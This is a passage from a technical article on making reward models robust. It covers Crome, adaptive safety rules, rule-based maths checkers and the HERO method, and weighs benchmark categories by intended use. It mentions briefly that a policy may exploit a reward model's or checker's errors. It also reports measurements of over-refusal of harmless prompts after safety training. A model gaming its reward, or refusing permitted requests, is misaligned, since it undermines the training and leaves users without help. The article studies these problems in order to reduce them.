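The results on reWordBench's altered items are even more uneven. Crome beats RRM on 21 of 23 alterations in the 9B pairwise comparison. It leads by 24.5 points when the maths answer formats are swapped, which suggests that it relies less on the box. But it trails by 31.1 points when the losing program's code is added after the winning one, where it never runs. (The original test items were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt them.)

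Part of Crome's improvement may come from Gemini's own knowledge. When a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, writes the lists and rewrites instead, the accuracy of Crome's 9B pairwise model drops by 3.6 points on Chat Hard, 3.6 on safety and 3.3 on reasoning. It still beats RRM on safety and reasoning, but falls 3.3 points behind it on Chat Hard. Srivastava and colleagues argue that Crome does more than copy its teacher, because the trained reward models outscore both teachers on RewardBench. This is some evidence, but a model can write a useful contrast between two answers without being good at picking the better one.

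### Which ties help

Srivastava and colleagues also trained versions of the 9B pairwise model with other kinds of tie. These are the gains over RRM in average RewardBench accuracy:

| Ties added to the rewritten pairs | Gain over RRM |
|---|---|
| None | +3.5 |
| Two answers under an unrelated prompt | +5.4 |
| An answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 |
| The chosen answer and a rejected one rewritten to match its content | +3.4 |
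| Unrelated prompts and matched content together | +4.6 |

On this average, only the ties with unrelated prompts score higher than using no ties. Paraphrases and matched content score slightly lower, although the paper says that every kind of tie is better than none. The rewritten pairs alone account for 3.5 points of Crome's 5.4-point advantage over RRM, so most of that advantage comes from training the model to be sensitive to quality.

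Srivastava and colleagues give their category results only in a chart. They report that ties under unrelated prompts do best on Chat Hard, and that matched-content ties do best overall on reWordBench. A developer whose reward model lost accuracy in safety or reasoning can learn little from these results about which ties to choose.

Another control replaced the prompt-specific qualities with five features that are usually spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. This clearly lowered accuracy, so a developer who copies the method for one category should choose the qualities carefully. For maths, they might be correct arithmetic and complete derivations.

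### Picking answers with Crome

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the gains hold in best-of-N selection, where Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote N answers to each prompt and each pairwise reward model picked one. On GSM8K, Crome's picks were correct more often than the baseline's and RRM's across the values of N they tried. The chart's scale runs only from 85% to 89%, so the advantage is a few points at most.

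WildGuardTest measures how often harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, draw harmful answers. These are the rates for the selected answers, in per cent:

| Answers to choose from (N) | Baseline | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Selection with a larger N increases the share of harmful answers for all three reward models, including a 7-point rise for Crome. The share rises more slowly for Crome, so its advantage grows with N, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise. The answers Crome picked refused harmless prompts only slightly more often than the baseline's did, so its lower rate of harmful answers did not come from being much more cautious.

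### Safety rules that fit each pair

When only one category has lost accuracy, a small amount of targeted data may be enough. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this for safety by further training Skywork's 8B reward model on 1,000 pairs. (They are not the group behind the mutual-information penalty.)

Their method draws on a pool of 100 safety rules that GPT-4 wrote, such as "Accept the response that condemn violence." Llama 3 70B scores both answers on each rule, and the method selects the five rules with the largest

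|score of A − score of B| + γ × similarity of the rule to the prompt,

where γ sets the importance of relevance. The answer with the higher average over those five rules becomes the chosen one. To save computation, a 3B model learns to predict which five rules to use, so the larger model has to apply only those.

Li and colleagues prove that choosing the rules whose scores for the two replies differ most gives the most information about the true preference. The proof assumes that a rule is more likely to be right when its two scores are further apart, which is doubtful for rules that don't suit the prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks the model to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. The selected rules favour politeness, so the less sarcastic reply gets the higher score.

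These are the results on RewardBench, with the main version in the second row:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's model, no further training | 96.6 | 87.9 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 pairs, two passes | 92.2 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 1,000 pairs, three passes | 95.3 | 85.5 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
| 2,000 pairs, one pass | 81.6 | 87.9 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

The main version gains 2.4 points on safety but loses 4.4 on chat and 2.0 on reasoning, and the plain average of the four categories falls by 0.7. Li and colleagues fairly describe the model as still competitive outside safety, but it would not satisfy a developer who wanted to repair one category without harming others. The three trained versions have almost the same safety score, while their chat scores range from 81.6 to 95.3. Because the target category may not distinguish between training settings,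 developers should use the other categories to choose among them.

The safety gain is uneven too. The main version ranks about 26 more refusal items correctly, but 8 fewer of the harmless prompts that it should answer. Nineteen of those 26 are Do-Not-Answer items, where accuracy rises from 77.2% to 91.2%. On XSTest, accuracy rises from 95.5% to 97.4% on prompts the model should refuse and falls from 96.4% to 93.2% on prompts it should answer. The estimated AUC stays at about 0.99, so the training seems to have shifted the model toward refusals on XSTest without making it better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

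More training increases this effect. With 1,000 pairs, accuracy on the harmless prompts falls from 94.0% after one pass to 90.0% after four. Li and colleagues find the same trade-off when they relabel 5,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons with their rules. Training on the new labels instead of the originals raises Do-Not-Answer accuracy from 72.8% to 90.1%, but lowers accuracy on the harmless prompts from 94.0% to 89.6%. A developer who uses this remedy should add harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with rules that favour answering them.

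### Checking maths answers directly

Developers can often avoid the problem for maths. If the correct answer is known, a program can compare it with the policy's final answer, so the reward model's accuracy on maths matters much less. For code, unit tests can check the policy's output.

Rule-based rewards of this kind are now common in training for reasoning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a design that gives 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. It then adds 2 points for a correct answer, or subtracts 1.5 for a wrong answer and 2 for a missing or unreadable one. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), a study of maths training, also used rules instead of a neural reward model, because of the risk that a policy will exploit the model's errors in large-scale training. Extra rewards for good intermediate steps improved its results by only 1 point.

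The main weakness is that a program may not recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, current systems often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification for this reason. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured the problem on 250 maths questions with answers that are hard to verify. Three language models each answered every question, and several checkers and a maths reward model judged the 750 answers:

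| Judge | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Math-Verify, standard library | 38.6 | 1.6 |
| Math-Verify, version in the verl training library | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5 | 6.3 |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7 | 46.4 |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4 | 18.1 |

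The choice of checker matters. The best one accepts no wrong answers and more correct ones than the reward model does at its strict threshold. At its lenient threshold, the reward model accepts nearly all the correct answers but also almost half of the wrong ones.

A strong language model can serve as the checker when rules fail. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong checker matters most when answers to the training questions are hard to verify. It seems to matter less for competition problems with numerical answers. But the language model can make mistakes that a policy might learn to exploit, so this approach loses part of the advantage of a fixed rule.

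HERO, a method from Tao and colleagues, combines a checker with a learned reward model. For each prompt, the checker sorts the policy's answers into accepted and rejected groups. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each group, to between 1 − β and 1 + β for accepted answers and between −α and α for rejected ones. As long as α + β is less than 1, no rejected answer can outscore an accepted one.

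Suppose α and β are both 0.1. Two accepted answers have reward model scores of 1 and 3, and two rejected ones have scores of 2 and 5. The accepted answers end up with 0.9 and 1.1, and the rejected ones with −0.1 and 0.1. The rejected answer that scored 5, the highest of the four, still ends up below both accepted ones. So if the checker is right, a reward model that has become worse at maths can do only limited harm.

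The reward model is still useful because a checker alone can't rank answers that all pass or all fail. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so with only a checker it would learn nothing from these groups. HERO also gives prompts up to twice the normal weight when the reward model's scores vary widely, and as little as half when they hardly vary.

On hard-to-verify maths tests, a 4B Qwen model scored 66.3% after training with HERO, 57.1% with the checker alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. The checker was apparently the standard Math-Verify library, which missed most correct answers in the earlier test, so a better checker might have narrowed the gap. Tao and colleagues found that simply blending the two rewards made training unstable, so the separation into groups seems important.

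None of this helps when nobody knows the answer, as with most questions users ask. Nor does it teach a policy to explain its work well. One system reviewed in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* therefore trains on checkable problems first, then on preference data to improve the model's language.

### Weighting categories by intended use

Sometimes no remedy is available, and the developer has to choose between the baseline and the model with the robustness fix. The choice depends on what the reward model is for. This table applies two sets of weights to the changes that Liu and colleagues found in their 9B model. The second set is for a hypothetical product used mostly for reasoning.

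| Category | Change (points) | Contribution with equal weights | Share of use | Contribution by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.26 | −0.32 | 20% | −0.25 |
| Chat Hard | +14.03 | +3.51 | 10% | +1.40 |
| Safety | +5.36 | +1.34 | 10% | +0.54 |
| Reasoning | −3.96 | −0.99 | 60% | −2.38 |
| Total | | +3.54 | 100% | −0.69 |

The fix gains 3.5 points with equal weights but loses 0.7 with this product's weights. If the other three categories keep their proportions, the fix breaks even at a reasoning share of about 52%. The 0.7-point loss is slightly less than one standard error, counting only the error from sampling benchmark items, so these scores show that the fix's large average gain disappears for this product, but not that the baseline is better.

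The result is sensitive to weights that are hard to estimate. Moving 5 percentage points of use from chat to Chat Hard is enough to bring the total just above zero. Chat Hard consists mostly of items designed to fool a judge, so a developer would have to sample the policy's answers to find out how often polished but off-target answers occur.

Some errors also do more damage than others, and favouring a harmful answer may be worse than favouring a wrong sum. In this example, the fix's benefits and harms balance if a safety error is about 2.3 times as harmful as any other error. Some developers may prefer a fixed limit, such as rejecting any fix that lowers accuracy on harmful requests by more than 1 point, because a weighted average lets gains elsewhere offset such a loss.

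Checking reasoning answers with programs changes the calculation more than any plausible adjustment to the weights. If programs could check all of these answers, the reward model's lost accuracy on them would no longer count, and the fix would gain the product 1.7 points overall. Checking about 30% would be enough to break even, assuming the reward model loses the same accuracy on the rest.
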